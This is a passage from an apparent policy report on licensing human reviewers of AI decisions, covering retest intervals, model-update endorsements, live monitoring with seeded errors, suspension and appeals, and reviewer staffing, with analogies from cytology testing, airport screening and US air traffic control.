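A reviewer who returns from six months' leave should first work under supervision, as a reactor operator would, with a licensed colleague countersigning each decision. In forty hours at ten cases an hour, the reviewer would handle 400 cases, about 20 of them with faulty AI proposals if the error rate is 5 per cent. The reviewer would then take a short unaided test, because a supervisor who works from the same AI proposals could miss the same errors.

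### Choosing a retest interval

The date of the next test should depend on how far above the standard a reviewer started and how quickly skill fades. Suppose a reviewer qualifies with 25 per cent more capability than the licence requires and loses 5 per cent of the remaining capability each month. Capability here means Gan and Gan's measure, the square of the reviewer's unaided d′ minus the square of an untrained person's.

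If the required capability is 1, the reviewer has 1.25 × 0.95ⁿ after n months. That is 1.018 after four months and 0.967 after five, so the reviewer falls below the standard during the fifth month. The general formula for the number of months is:

months = ln(1 + margin) ÷ −ln(1 − monthly loss)

For this reviewer it gives 0.223 ÷ 0.0513, or about 4.35 months. The table shows how much the answer depends on the two inputs.

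| Margin above the standard | 2% lost a month | 5% lost a month | 10% lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 months | 1.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 25% | 11.0 months | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 20.1 months | 7.9 months | 3.8 months |

Suppose the licence requires a reviewer to catch 90 per cent of errors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. On Gan and Gan's assumption about untrained people, the reviewer with the 25 per cent margin starts by catching about 95 per cent. Without further practice, that reviewer would catch about 78 per cent at an annual retest, after more than seven months below standard. To stay above 90 per cent all year, a reviewer would have to start at about 99 per cent, which few candidates could manage.

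Regular practice lengthens the interval considerably. If practice each month restores half the amount lost in the first month, the reviewer with the 25 per cent margin stays above the standard for nearly ten months. An authority could let deployers choose between frequent tests with little practice and less frequent tests with more practice. Most would probably choose more practice, since a full examination takes a reviewer away from work for a week.

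The 5 per cent loss is hypothetical, and no study described here measures the real rate for people who review AI decisions. The colonoscopy results cannot be used to estimate it, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed before they began using AI. Skill may also fade quickly at first and slowly later, in which case the formula would schedule the first retest too late.

A new scheme would have to measure the rate of decline itself, using the average across many reviewers. Over four months, the reviewer's d′ would fall by about 0.31, from about 3.26 to 2.95. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases in each test, the standard error of the difference between one reviewer's two scores is about 0.40, which is larger than the fall. Averaging over 50 reviewers reduces the standard error to about 0.06, which is small enough to detect the decline.

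Luck in the first test can distort the estimate of skill loss. Some people pass because they had a good day, and they will tend to score lower next time even if they have forgotten nothing. Gan and Gan suggest scoring two separate halves of each test and using one to correct for chance in the other. Without a correction like this, an authority would overestimate the loss and test people too often.

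Until it has its own data, an authority could give reviewers a short unaided test every four months and a full examination once a year. It should schedule each test early enough for the result to arrive before the reviewer is likely to fall below the standard. If pooled scores hardly decline over the first year, it can lengthen the interval between tests.

### What a model update does to an endorsement

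The draft licence includes an endorsement for a named fraud-scoring system, but the system's underlying model can change under the same name. Many products run on general-purpose models that their makers replace frequently. The AI company Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 about two months apart in 2026. A deployer does not have to adopt every release, but its supplier may adopt one without asking.

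An update can reduce the system's errors and still harm more people. Suppose the old version often treated a late tax record as a fall in income, and reviewers learned to check the record's date. The new version reads dates correctly but sometimes misinterprets claimants' letters. The old version made 500 wrong proposals in every 10,000 and reviewers caught 90 per cent of them, so 50 got through. The new version makes 200, but reviewers who still look mainly at the tax record catch half of them, so 100 get through.

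Full retesting after every update would catch this problem, but the burden would be heavy. The practical examination described earlier takes 40 hours in total, including work with and without the checking tool. If updates arrived every two months, each reviewer would spend 240 hours a year, or six working weeks, on examinations. The examiner would also need a large supply of new cases. Deployers would have a reason to postpone updates, including those that fix serious errors.

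**Short training on the differences** is much cheaper. In Colorado, it could start from the update notice that developers must send to deployers, but a supplier may know that its model has improved on average without knowing which benefit claims it now gets wrong. Training also needs a final test, which would take a day if it had 40 errors of the new kind and 40 sound cases. If the pass mark is 33 of the 40 errors, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of such errors has about a 96 per cent chance of reaching it, and one who catches 70 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance.

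Retesting reviewers only when a system's error patterns change would spare them a retest after harmless updates, and it would also cover changes that occur without an update. Gaube and colleagues list model drift, a change in a system's performance over time, among the main difficulties of oversight, and a rule based only on version numbers would miss it.

The difficulty is recognising that the pattern has changed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a measure for software in which one AI model writes code and another checks it. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the first model's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio above 1 means the checker is worse at spotting that model's flaws than the planted ones.

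The same ratio could be calculated for human reviewers. If they miss 10 per cent of planted errors and 12 per cent of the system's own, the ratio is 1.2. If they still miss 10 per cent of planted errors after an update but 30 per cent of the system's own, the ratio rises to 3, and they need retesting. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the change in the ratio is more informative than its level.

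This method is slow because someone has to find the system's real errors first. At a 5 per cent error rate, independent caseworkers would have to decide about 1,000 claims to find 50 errors, and the new version would already be stopping people's payments while they worked. If reviewers had missed 15 of those 50 errors, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent.

The agency can get an earlier warning by running the old and new versions of the system on the same past claims, with known correct answers, before the update goes live. An examiner would then sort each version's errors by type. If the mix is much the same, the endorsement continues and reviewers need only a briefing. If a new kind of error appears or a rare one becomes common, reviewers take the one-day test before reviewing the new version's proposals. A full retest would be necessary only if most of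 the errors are unfamiliar or the system takes on a new task, such as proposing prosecutions. Repeating the comparison every month, with recent claims added, would help reveal drift and any unannounced update by the supplier.

No published trial seems to have tested any of these policies with people who review AI decisions, so the thresholds would be a matter of judgement at first. The supplier and the agency would both prefer to hear that nothing important has changed, so the examiner should choose the past claims and classify the errors. The endorsement should lapse if the agency installs an update without waiting for the result.

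## Monitoring, suspension, retraining and revocation

Reviewers know when they are being tested, and many will read more carefully then than on a busy afternoon at work. A licensing authority therefore also needs evidence from the live queue, and a procedure for acting on it that removes weak reviewers reasonably quickly without ending a competent person's career over a run of bad luck.

### Evidence from the live queue

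Ghanem lists indicators of whether a person's review of an AI system is effective. Four of them would suit the benefits reviewer: the share of seeded errors the reviewer catches, the override rate compared with the system's measured error rate, the time spent on each case, and whether the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. His article is conceptual and offers no experimental evidence of how well the indicators work.

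Seeded errors give the most direct evidence because the examiner knows the right answer. In live work, the software must withdraw each planted proposal whatever the reviewer decides, so that no claimant loses money because of a test. Reviewers could cheat by warning each other about planted cases. Ghanem recommends treating test cases as sensitive and changing them regularly, because an adversary who learns the cases can adapt to them. The examiner must also plant sound proposals, as in the entrance examination, to expose reviewers who reject nearly everything.

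The override rate is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose the system gets 5 per cent of its proposals wrong and a reviewer decides 400 a week. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound proposals, 18 of the week's 37 overrides will be right and 19 wrong. A colleague who rejected 37 proposals at random would have the same override rate but catch only about two errors. If an update cut the system's error rate to 2 per cent, the first reviewer's overrides would fall to about 27 a week with no change in skill. The rate is most useful when it is zero because, as Ghanem points out, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing.

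Review time is mainly useful for identifying reviewers who are not reading the files. Nobody can read a twenty-page file in eight seconds, so a reviewer who approves fifty suspensions at that pace has not checked them. Above some minimum, review time is a poor measure of care, because an experienced reviewer may know exactly which page to look at, and a careless one can leave the file open without reading it. If managers penalise fast decisions, reviewers will learn to wait before submitting them.

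Having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's proposal, as in the examination's test for copying, makes it harder for them to rely on the AI. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance. A reviewer in a hurry can get around this by entering "keep paying" every time and then accepting whatever the system proposes, so the examiner should score the first answers separately. Deciding every claim twice would also take up much of the time the system was meant to save, so the agency could require a first judgement in one case in ten, chosen at random.

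None of these measures finds the errors that a reviewer has already let through, so someone has to read approved cases again. The laboratory in *Performance of the Cellslide® automated liquid-based cytology system amongst HIV-positive women* does this with cervical smears, which are only an analogy for benefit claims. It gives every smear reported as negative a rapid second review, has two people evaluate every positive one, and retrains and closely monitors anyone whose work falls short. In a benefits office, the second reader should not see the first reviewer's decision, because it could influence their own.

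### Threat image projection at airports

Airports already test screeners with planted threats during live work, though screening a bag is only an analogy for checking a claim. A threat image projection system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the threat, and the share reported is the screener's hit rate. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so the planted images also give them practice and feedback they would not otherwise get.

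Many countries require threat image projection. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before screening again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one airport.

For that study, 51 screeners judged how realistic 600 of the planted images looked. They found 34 per cent unrealistic in some way. In some images the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed an implausible hiding place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of the images where the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those where it was inside a bag.

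Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the researchers think hit rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider the rates suitable for comparing screeners, partly because those who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test. The hit rate also excludes false alarms, so a screener could raise it by stopping more bags.

A planted benefit error could look just as artificial if, for example, it included a letter in a format the agency no longer used. The examiner could avoid this by reusing real errors found on appeal, with new names and dates.

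### How much a bad score proves

Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50), or 4.2 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, or about 8 points either way. A more exact method gives a range of about 79 to 96 per cent, so the reviewer could be missing anywhere from about one error in 25 to about one in five.

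A single week is much weaker evidence. If the examiner plants five errors a week, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent in the long run has about an 8 per cent chance of missing two or more in any given week. In an office of 50 such reviewers, about four would miss that many each week, so disciplining them for it would mostly punish bad luck.

Ten weeks of seeding gives 50 errors, enough for a rough decision. The table shows how often reviewers of different ability would fail each of two possible thresholds, assuming the errors are equally difficult and independent.

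| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | Reviewer who catches 90% | Reviewer who catches 80% | Reviewer who catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 or fewer | 12% | 81% | 99% |
| 39 or fewer | 1% | 42% | 92% |

The higher threshold is suitable for a warning, since it picks up most weak reviewers but also one good reviewer in eight. The lower one is suitable for something more serious, but not for revocation. Even if 200 reviewers all catch 90 per cent, with five ten-week periods a year, about nine scores a year would be 39 or less by chance.

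Waiting ten weeks for this evidence matters to claimants because, at 400 cases a week and a 5 per cent error rate, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors lets through about 60 wrong proposals in that time, compared with 20 for one who catches 90 per cent. Planting 20 errors a week would produce the same evidence in two and a half weeks and add only 5 per cent to the reviewer's workload. It would also double the number of errors in the queue, which would probably make reviewers more alert. The extra alertness would be welcome as long as the agency kept planting errors at the same rate.

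### The test for people who read cervical smears

The United States has a detailed procedure for restricting people after poor test scores. It applies to laboratory staff who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. Congress required the test in 1988, but only one state had introduced it before 2005, according to Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*. The current steps are in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories*:

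1. Each reader takes a test of 10 slides at least once a year, with a limit of two hours and a pass mark of 90 per cent.
2. A reader who fails must take another 10-slide test within 45 days of the laboratory learning of the failure. The rule does not restrict the reader's work in the meantime.
3. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide remedial training. Someone must also re-examine every slide the reader evaluates from then on, until the reader scores at least 90 per cent on a 20-slide test.
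4. A reader who fails the 20-slide test must stop reading these slides immediately. To resume, the reader needs at least 35 hours of formal education and a pass on another 20-slide test.

Missing a retest without an excuse counts as failing it. If the laboratory does not take these steps, the government can bar it from this kind of testing or suspend its Medicare and Medicaid payments for the work. The legal penalties fall on the employer, although the reader can lose the right to read slides.

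A reader who calls one high-grade lesion or cancer normal fails the test, even if every other answer is correct. On the 10-slide test, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 5 for this mistake, so nine correct answers and one such mistake give a failing score of 85. Calling a normal slide high-grade earns 0 or 5 points, depending on the reader's job, so a reader with nine correct answers and one false alarm still passes. The 20-slide test awards 5 points for a correct answer and deducts 10 for missing a high-grade lesion, so nineteen correct answers and one such miss also give 85.

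Because so much depends on one slide, each slide must be fair. Three pathologists must agree on its answer, and a biopsy must confirm any cancer or precancerous lesion. Birdsong and colleagues argue that this is not enough, citing a programme in which experts had agreed on the answers in advance, yet practising readers gave inconsistent answers on 9 per cent of the high-grade slides made by the conventional method and 17.6 per cent of those made by a newer one. A competent reader could fail because of such a slide. Birdsong and colleagues want every slide tried out on working readers first and withdrawn if results on it get worse, since stains fade and glass gets scratched.

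They also object that the test ignores computer-assisted screening and tests readers individually, although at work readers can consult a colleague about a difficult slide. They see no evidence that skill declines within a year and recommend testing every five years. They wrote for a consortium of professional bodies whose members have to take the test, so they had an interest in making it less frequent. The argument for a long interval is also weaker for people who review AI output, because an update to the system can change the errors they need to find.

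Retests, like retakes of the entrance examination, protect good readers but also let weak ones through. Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer is marked either right or wrong, with no penalties. A reader who is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 9 per cent chance of failing the first test but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of failing all three. A reader who is right 80 per cent of the time has only about a 31 per cent chance of failing all three, and so would probably keep working. The real scoring would catch more of the readers who miss serious lesions.

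### From a warning to revocation

A procedure for the benefits reviewer could combine the cytology steps with live monitoring. The numbers below are only a starting point. A separate limit on false alarms would need similar steps.

1. A reviewer who catches 42 or fewer of 50 seeded errors gets a warning. The examiner goes through the missed cases with the reviewer, and the deployer checks whether the workload, the software or a recent update could be responsible.
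2. A reviewer who catches 39 or fewer, or gets two warnings in a row, moves to restricted duties. A licensed colleague countersigns every approval, as for a reactor operator returning after too little practice, and the reviewer takes a short test within two weeks.
3. If the reviewer fails that test, the authority suspends the licence. The reviewer stops approving proposals but stays on full pay.
4. The deployer provides about 35 hours of retraining, mainly on the kinds of error the reviewer missed.
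5. The reviewer then takes the full practical examination again, with new cases.
6. If the reviewer fails twice, with more retraining in between, the authority revokes the licence. The former holder may apply again after a year as a new candidate.

The cytology rule has no equivalent of the last step. A reader can keep studying and retaking the test indefinitely, without reading patients' slides in the meantime. That may be kinder, but the employer keeps paying someone who may never return to the work. A final decision avoids this and lets the agency recruit a replacement.

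Misconduct needs a faster procedure because training will not correct it. If a reviewer has approved files without opening them, lent a login to a colleague or invented the judgements recorded before the AI's answer, the authority should suspend the licence at once and hold a hearing. The authority should not treat a missed error as misconduct, however serious the result, unless separate evidence shows dishonesty or a refusal to do the work.

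### Suspension, appeals and the register

The deployer should be able to take a reviewer off the queue the same day, since claimants could lose rent money while an outside body considers the evidence. But the deployer should not control the licence. A manager could use suspension to get rid of a reviewer who rejects too many proposals, so reviewers would need protection from dismissal much like that proposed for the AI Architect. An agency that is short of staff may instead be tempted to ignore poor scores, because every suspension leaves fewer people to clear the queue. The authority should therefore receive the seeded results directly from the examiner. If it does not confirm a removal within, say, ten working days, the reviewer should return to work.

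Many appeals will probably concern the answer key, because even trained specialists often disagree about borderline cases. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* reports a study of almost 5,000 smears in which agreement on two milder kinds of abnormality was only 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In another study, the share of smears reported as abnormal ranged from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent across four American laboratories with similar patients. Benefit decisions that depend on whether a claimant's explanation is believable could be just as contentious.

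A reviewer who appeals should be able to see the disputed cases. Three caseworkers who know neither the reviewer's decision nor the official answer could decide them again, and the authority would drop any case on which they disagreed. Suppose a reviewer caught 39 of 50 errors, and the caseworkers disagree about two of the 11 missed. The score becomes 39 out of 48, or 81 per cent, above the 80 per cent needed to avoid restricted duties. Reviewers should also be able to appeal over their working conditions, for example if the software was hiding documents that week or a manager had doubled the quota. During the appeal, a colleague would continue to countersign approvals, or the suspension would continue on full pay.

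Without a shared register, a reviewer who lost a licence in one city could take the same job in another. The section of the cytology rule that bars readers does not create a register of them, so a new employer would have to learn of the bar some other way. A register for AI reviewers should show whether each licence is active, restricted, suspended or revoked, and deployers should have to check it before giving anyone access to the queue. It should also show any outstanding retest, so that a reviewer cannot resign the day before one and start afresh elsewhere. The register need not include detailed scores, and the authority could remove a suspension from the record some time after the reviewer passed a retest.

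Suspending a reviewer does not help the people whose cases that reviewer has already approved. After a second failure, the cytology rule requires someone to re-examine the reader's later slides, but not the earlier ones. An AI scheme should require re-examination of earlier cases too, at least those from the period covered by the poor score and preferably all those since the reviewer last passed a test.

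In ten weeks, the reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors makes about 3,700 approvals, around 60 of them wrong. Rereading all 3,700 at six minutes each would take about 370 hours. The agency should start with cases in which a claimant is still going without money. If the reviewer mostly missed late tax records, the agency can then search for other files containing one. It should pay back any money it wrongly withheld, without waiting for the claimant to appeal.

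### Who takes the blame

A procedure for punishing reviewers could make it easier to blame them for faults they did not cause. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its owner, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Htin makes the same point by calling the safety driver in the Uber crash a "liability sponge".

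A licence could make this worse because it attaches a name and a qualification to every approval. When a wrongly suspended claimant is evicted, the agency could point out that a licensed reviewer had checked the case, without mentioning how little time the reviewer had for each one.

Live monitoring can help show whether a reviewer or the agency is at fault if the examiner gives the same seeded errors to many reviewers. If one of 40 reviewers misses an error that the others catch, the problem is probably that reviewer, but if 30 miss it, the agency should examine its training, screens and quotas before it examines individuals. Records of workload and software faults also help show who is at fault, and the authority should hold copies because the records could embarrass the deployer.

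A reviewer who approves cases without reading them has real control over the outcome and should lose the licence. For honest errors, it would be fairer for the deployer to compensate the claimant and for the reviewer to face no more than the retraining and retesting that a poor score would bring anyway. If reviewers were fined for wrong approvals but not for wrong rejections, their safest course would be to reject every proposal.

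### Bauer's model of penalties

Bauer's proposed contractual pledge would penalize the firm that provides the oversight. Only a firm with capable people could afford to pledge a large penalty. His 2026 model addresses how large a penalty the courts would enforce, but does not cover fines on individual reviewers.

The penalty has to exceed the client's loss because the client can collect it only after proving the failure. Bauer assumes that proof becomes harder when the checker and the system under review share an underlying AI model, since they tend to make the same mistakes. The smallest penalty that works, as a multiple of the loss, is:

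multiple = 1 ÷ (chance of proof × (1 − share of common errors))

If the chance of proof is 80 per cent and the share of common errors is 40 per cent, the client can prove 48 per cent of failures. The penalty must then be about 2.1 times the loss, or £208,000 for a loss of £100,000. The firm must also be able to pay it from its own funds or through insurance.

Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty that large. Since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts have rejected a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that keeping human reviewers capable could count as such an interest, but only where the expected penalty is large enough to separate capable firms from the rest. The argument is circular, because large penalties protect that interest only if the market expects courts to enforce them, so enforcement depends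 on the market already expecting it.

For England, Bauer represents the circle as:

next expected multiple = 1 + 3 × (share of cases in which the current expected multiple is large enough)

If firms expect courts to award only the actual loss, the share is zero and the multiple stays at 1. If they expect a multiple of 4, the share is large enough in every case and the multiple stays at 4. Expectations that start below a tipping point of about 1.77 fall to 1, where firms cannot use any promise to show that their reviewers are capable, and those that start above it rise to 4.

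A shortage of insurance could push expectations below the tipping point. In one of Bauer's examples, firms can suddenly cover only 1.5 times the loss. The expected multiple recovers if cover returns after one period, but if the shortage lasts three periods, the multiple falls to 1 and remains there even after insurers return. Bauer concludes that keeping some cover available throughout is worth more than restoring generous cover later.

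The mathematics is careful, and a proof-checking program has verified part of it, but the program cannot check the legal assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised reviewers' capability as a legitimate interest, and he accepts that one contrary ruling would defeat the model in that country. The English maximum of 4 comes from a single dispute over a default interest rate. With other plausible inputs, the tipping point ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2. In his model, the United States and Austria have no tipping point because their courts keep penalties close to the actual loss. Firms could also avoid the limit by structuring the payment as a price adjustment instead of a penalty, though drafting such a contract has its own costs.

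Bauer declares that he founded and manages Aegis Compliance and Strategies, a compliance advisory firm, and that he wrote and published a practitioners' book drawing on this research. The firm could gain business from a market in guaranteed oversight. He has made his code public, so others can check the calculations.

The model suggests one reason not to rely on personal fines. Even in Bauer's most favourable cases, the penalty has to be larger than the loss, but a reviewer with £10,000 in savings who causes a £30,000 loss can repay only a third of it. An employer or insurer would have to cover the rest. A contract between a benefits agency and an oversight firm might not help the claimant either, because the firm would pay the agency. The licensing law would have to give claimants their own right to compensation.

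## How many licensed reviewers a deployer needs

A replacement for a licensed reviewer may take a year or more to qualify, so a deployer that employs exactly as many as it needs today will probably run short before its next trainees finish. The right number depends on the workload, how much of it one reviewer can handle, how many reviewers leave and how long training takes.

### From hours to people

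A hypothetical gas utility has an AI system that proposes changes to pipeline pressure day and night. The utility wants two licensed reviewers on duty at all hours, which requires 2 × 24 × 365 = 17,520 hours of work a year. A full-time employee is paid for about 2,080 hours a year, but leave, sickness, breaks, meetings, practice and examinations take up many of them. If 1,200 hours remain for reviewing, the utility needs 17,520 ÷ 1,200 = 14.6 reviewers, which rounds up to 15.

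Suppose 15 per cent of reviewers leave each year, counting suspensions and lapsed licences, and a recruit takes a year to qualify. Only a trainee who has already started can replace someone who leaves in the coming months. Without such trainees, the utility has to operate for the year with the reviewers it has.

If the utility starts the year with 18 reviewers, it would have about 15 left at the end on average (18 × 0.85 = 15.3), but in more than a quarter of years it would have fewer than 15. The binomial distribution gives the chance of having enough, assuming each person decides independently whether to leave.

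| Reviewers at the start | Average left after a year | Chance that at least 15 remain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.8 | 9% |
| 18 | 15.3 | 72% |
| 19 | 16.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 17.0 | 93% |
| 21 | 17.9 | 97% |

With 21 reviewers, the utility has a reserve of six and employs 40 per cent more people than it needs on duty. The six can reread approved cases, supervise trainees or prepare practice sets, provided that they can drop this work when a colleague leaves.

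The utility also has to keep recruiting. It can expect to lose about three of its 21 reviewers a year (21 × 0.15 = 3.15). If 60 per cent of trainees pass, replacing them takes 3.15 ÷ 0.6 = 5.25 trainees, so the utility should start six. There is still an 18 per cent chance that two or fewer will pass, and the utility would then have to make up the shortfall the following year.

A longer training lag requires a much larger reserve. If training took two years and no replacements were already in training, the utility would need 26 reviewers to have the same 97 per cent chance of keeping 15.

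### When many reviewers go at once

Reviewers do not always leave independently. A rival may hire a whole team, or an unpopular manager may drive one out. If a rival hires seven of the utility's 21 reviewers, the remaining 14 are one short of the 15 it needs. A one-in-ten chance of this each year lowers the utility's chance of finishing the year with at least 15 reviewers from 97 per cent to about 87 per cent. To lose seven and keep its original safety margin, the utility would need 28 reviewers. Long notice periods and better pay might be cheaper.

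No number of reviewers protects against a model update that invalidates every endorsement. If the supplier replaces the old version without warning, the utility will have no reviewers who can lawfully approve anything. It should therefore keep the old version running until at least 15 people have passed the test on the new one. That may take more than one round of testing. If each of its 21 reviewers has a 70 per cent chance of passing at the first attempt, the chance that at least 15 will do so is only about 55 per cent.

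Three measures can reduce these risks, each at a cost.

**Staggered renewal.** If all 21 reviewers sat their 40-hour annual examination in the same week, nobody would be free to review. Spreading the examinations over the year would occupy about two reviewers a month. But the examiner would have to run many small sittings instead of one and use more cases to guard against leaks. Staggering does not help with an update, which affects everyone regardless of renewal date.

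**Cross-endorsement.** A reviewer endorsed for two systems can move to whichever is short of people. On the assumptions used earlier, a second endorsement would take about 64 hours a year, 40 for the examination and 24 for practice. Giving one to all 21 reviewers would take 1,344 hours, which is more time than one person spends reviewing in a year. A second endorsement would also be of little use during an update to an underlying model that both systems share.

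**Shared reserves.** If five similar utilities each employed 21 reviewers, or 105 in total, there would be an 86 per cent chance that all five still had at least 15 at the end of the year. A shared pool of 96 would have a 97 per cent chance of covering all five, because they are unlikely to all lose many reviewers in the same year. But the 21 people beyond the 75 needed on the rosters would have to be able to work at any of the utilities. If each of them held four extra endorsements, the examinations and practice would take about 5,400 hours a year, equivalent to four or five reviewers, or about half of the nine jobs saved. The utilities would also have to agree in advance who gets help first, since one supplier's update could leave all of them short in the same week.

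### A reserve of skill

A full roster is no use if the people on it can no longer find errors. Gan and Gan therefore calculate a reserve of skill, for use when the automated checker fails. Suppose that reviewers need a capability of 1 to meet the detection target, that they lose 10 per cent of it in each period, and that new training first helps four periods after the failure. Reviewers who start at exactly 1 meet the target at first but then fall to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above throughout, they must start at:

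1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The exponent is three rather than four because no skill has faded yet when the decision is made at the moment of failure. In general, if a share q of capability survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the starting capability must be the required capability divided by q^(L − 1).

For example, catching 90 per cent of errors unaided at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires a capability of 8.31 on Gan and Gan's scale. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 11.4, which corresponds to catching about 96 per cent. Reviewers who must work without the checker for four periods should therefore be able to catch about 96 per cent of errors when it fails.

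Training already under way reduces the reserve needed, and reduces it more if it arrives sooner. If training will add 0.2 to capability two periods after the failure, reviewers can start with a capability of 1.125. If it arrives one period later, they have to start at 1.235 because they would otherwise fall below the standard while waiting for it. Practice during the failure also reduces the reserve if it keeps skills up, and so does an early repair.

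A deployer needs both this calculation and a count of people. The utility could fill its roster with twenty-one reviewers and still fail the detection target if each of them missed half the errors. Three excellent reviewers would meet the target, but they could not cover every night shift.

A deployer also needs to count the staff for each job separately. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions rose by 59.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9 per cent. Each area chair therefore had 14.1 submissions on average, up from 11.6. A deployer could license plenty of reviewers and still lack people qualified to direct them.

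A deployer can easily count the same loss in both reserves. In Gan and Gan's model, the share of capability that survives falls when trained staff leave, so a loss rate measured across a whole office may already include departures. Suppose 15 per cent of the utility's reviewers leave each year and the rest lose 5 per cent of their capability. The office as a whole then keeps 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent, of its capability.

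If the utility used that figure to set the skill standard for a year without new training, each reviewer would have to start 24 per cent above the requirement, although those who stay need to start only about 5 per cent above it. If the utility also hired extra people to cover departures, it would count those departures twice. The simplest way to avoid this is to measure skill loss by testing the same people twice, and to cover departures only in the headcount.

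### Air traffic control as a test

US air traffic controllers are a useful check on the method, although keeping aircraft apart is only analogous to approving an AI system's proposals. Controllers qualify separately for each facility, work around the clock and take years to train, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes detailed figures on them.

According to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), the FAA calculates how many people to hire by subtracting its current staff from its staffing target and adding expected losses. The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 12,563. The agency had 10,694 fully certified controllers in September 2025 and expected to lose 760 in the following fiscal year. By this formula, it would need 2,629 newly certified controllers (12,563 − 10,694 + 760).

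Getting that many people through training is much harder. According to *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, 43 per cent of inexperienced applicants from fiscal 2017 to 2022 who started at the FAA's training academy had left by 2024. At most 57 per cent will therefore qualify, slightly worse than the 60 per cent assumed for the utility. At that rate, certifying 2,629 controllers would take about 4,600 trainees. The FAA planned to hire 2,200 in fiscal 2026, but it already had about 3,100 new trainees and another 1,000 experienced controllers retraining after a move.

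The table compares the utility's assumptions with the controllers' figures.

| | Hypothetical utility | US air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Hours actually spent on the work, per person per year | 1,200 | About 830 |
| Qualified people lost each year | 15% | About 6.5% on the FAA's forecast, 9% according to the National Academies |
| Trainees who qualify | 60% | At most 57% |
| Time to qualify | 1 year | 4.8 to 5.5 years on average, counted from a provisional job offer |

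Controllers direct traffic on an average of 208 shifts a year, according to the National Academies, and for an average of 4.01 hours per eight-hour shift, according to the FAA. Multiplying the two gives the figure of 830 hours a year. If the utility's reviewers reviewed for only that long, it would need about 21 people instead of 15 to keep two on duty. With 15 per cent attrition, it would have to start with 29 to be at least 97 per cent sure of keeping 21. The assumption of 1,200 hours is therefore probably too high for work that needs continuous attention.

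The controllers' long training lag matters even more. If the utility needed 21 reviewers, lost 9 per cent a year and had to wait five years for replacements, it would need to start with about 34 to have 21 left when the replacements arrived. With a steady flow of trainees it could employ far fewer, but it would have to start training about four people every year, even when nobody seemed likely to leave.

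The lag depends partly on where the count begins. The FAA says that new hires can progress through training in two to three years, and it hires that far ahead of expected losses. GAO counts from the application and gives a range of two to six years. Part of the delay comes from outside training. GAO found that applicants who needed a further psychological evaluation waited an average of more than two years for it. An AI licensing authority with a slow background check could cause a similar shortage, even with good courses.

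The FAA expected to lose 760 certified controllers in fiscal 2026. Half would be promoted or transferred out of the controller workforce, and only 215 would retire. Similarly, an AI deployer that counted only resignations would underestimate its losses, because reviewers who become managers also leave a gap in the roster.

The FAA has tried to slow retirements by paying bonuses. Almost 400 controllers and supervisors took them in fiscal 2025, which cost about $12.3 million, or roughly $31,000 each. That is probably cheaper than training a replacement for five years. But only 24 per cent of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility, so many of those paid would have stayed anyway.

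Events that affected many people at once have badly damaged the supply of air traffic controllers, and a calculation that treats each trainee's success as independent would not have predicted them. Controllers hired after the 1981 strike reached retirement together, and retirements peaked in 2007. Budget cuts led to a hiring freeze in 2013, a 35-day government shutdown stopped all hiring and training in 2018–19, and the pandemic closed the academy for four months in 2020. GAO reports that the FAA planned to hire 910 trainees in fiscal 2021 but hired about 500.

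A shortage is also hard to fix quickly, because qualified people have to train the new ones. The National Academies name a shortage of former controllers willing to teach as the main limit on training. AVweb's *FAA Budget Request Seeks 2,300 Controller Trainees* also lists instructor availability as a constraint, along with an academy failure rate of over 30 per cent in fiscal 2024. The FAA says trainees take longer to certify when facilities regularly use them to fill gaps in the roster. An AI deployer that waited until it was short of reviewers would likewise have to take experienced people off the review queue to supervise recruits.

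The FAA forecasts that the United States will have 11,312 fully certified controllers at the end of fiscal 2028, about 1,250 fewer than the 2026 target. The total would still be just below the target if it included experienced controllers who are retraining at a new facility.

### The dispute over the controllers' target

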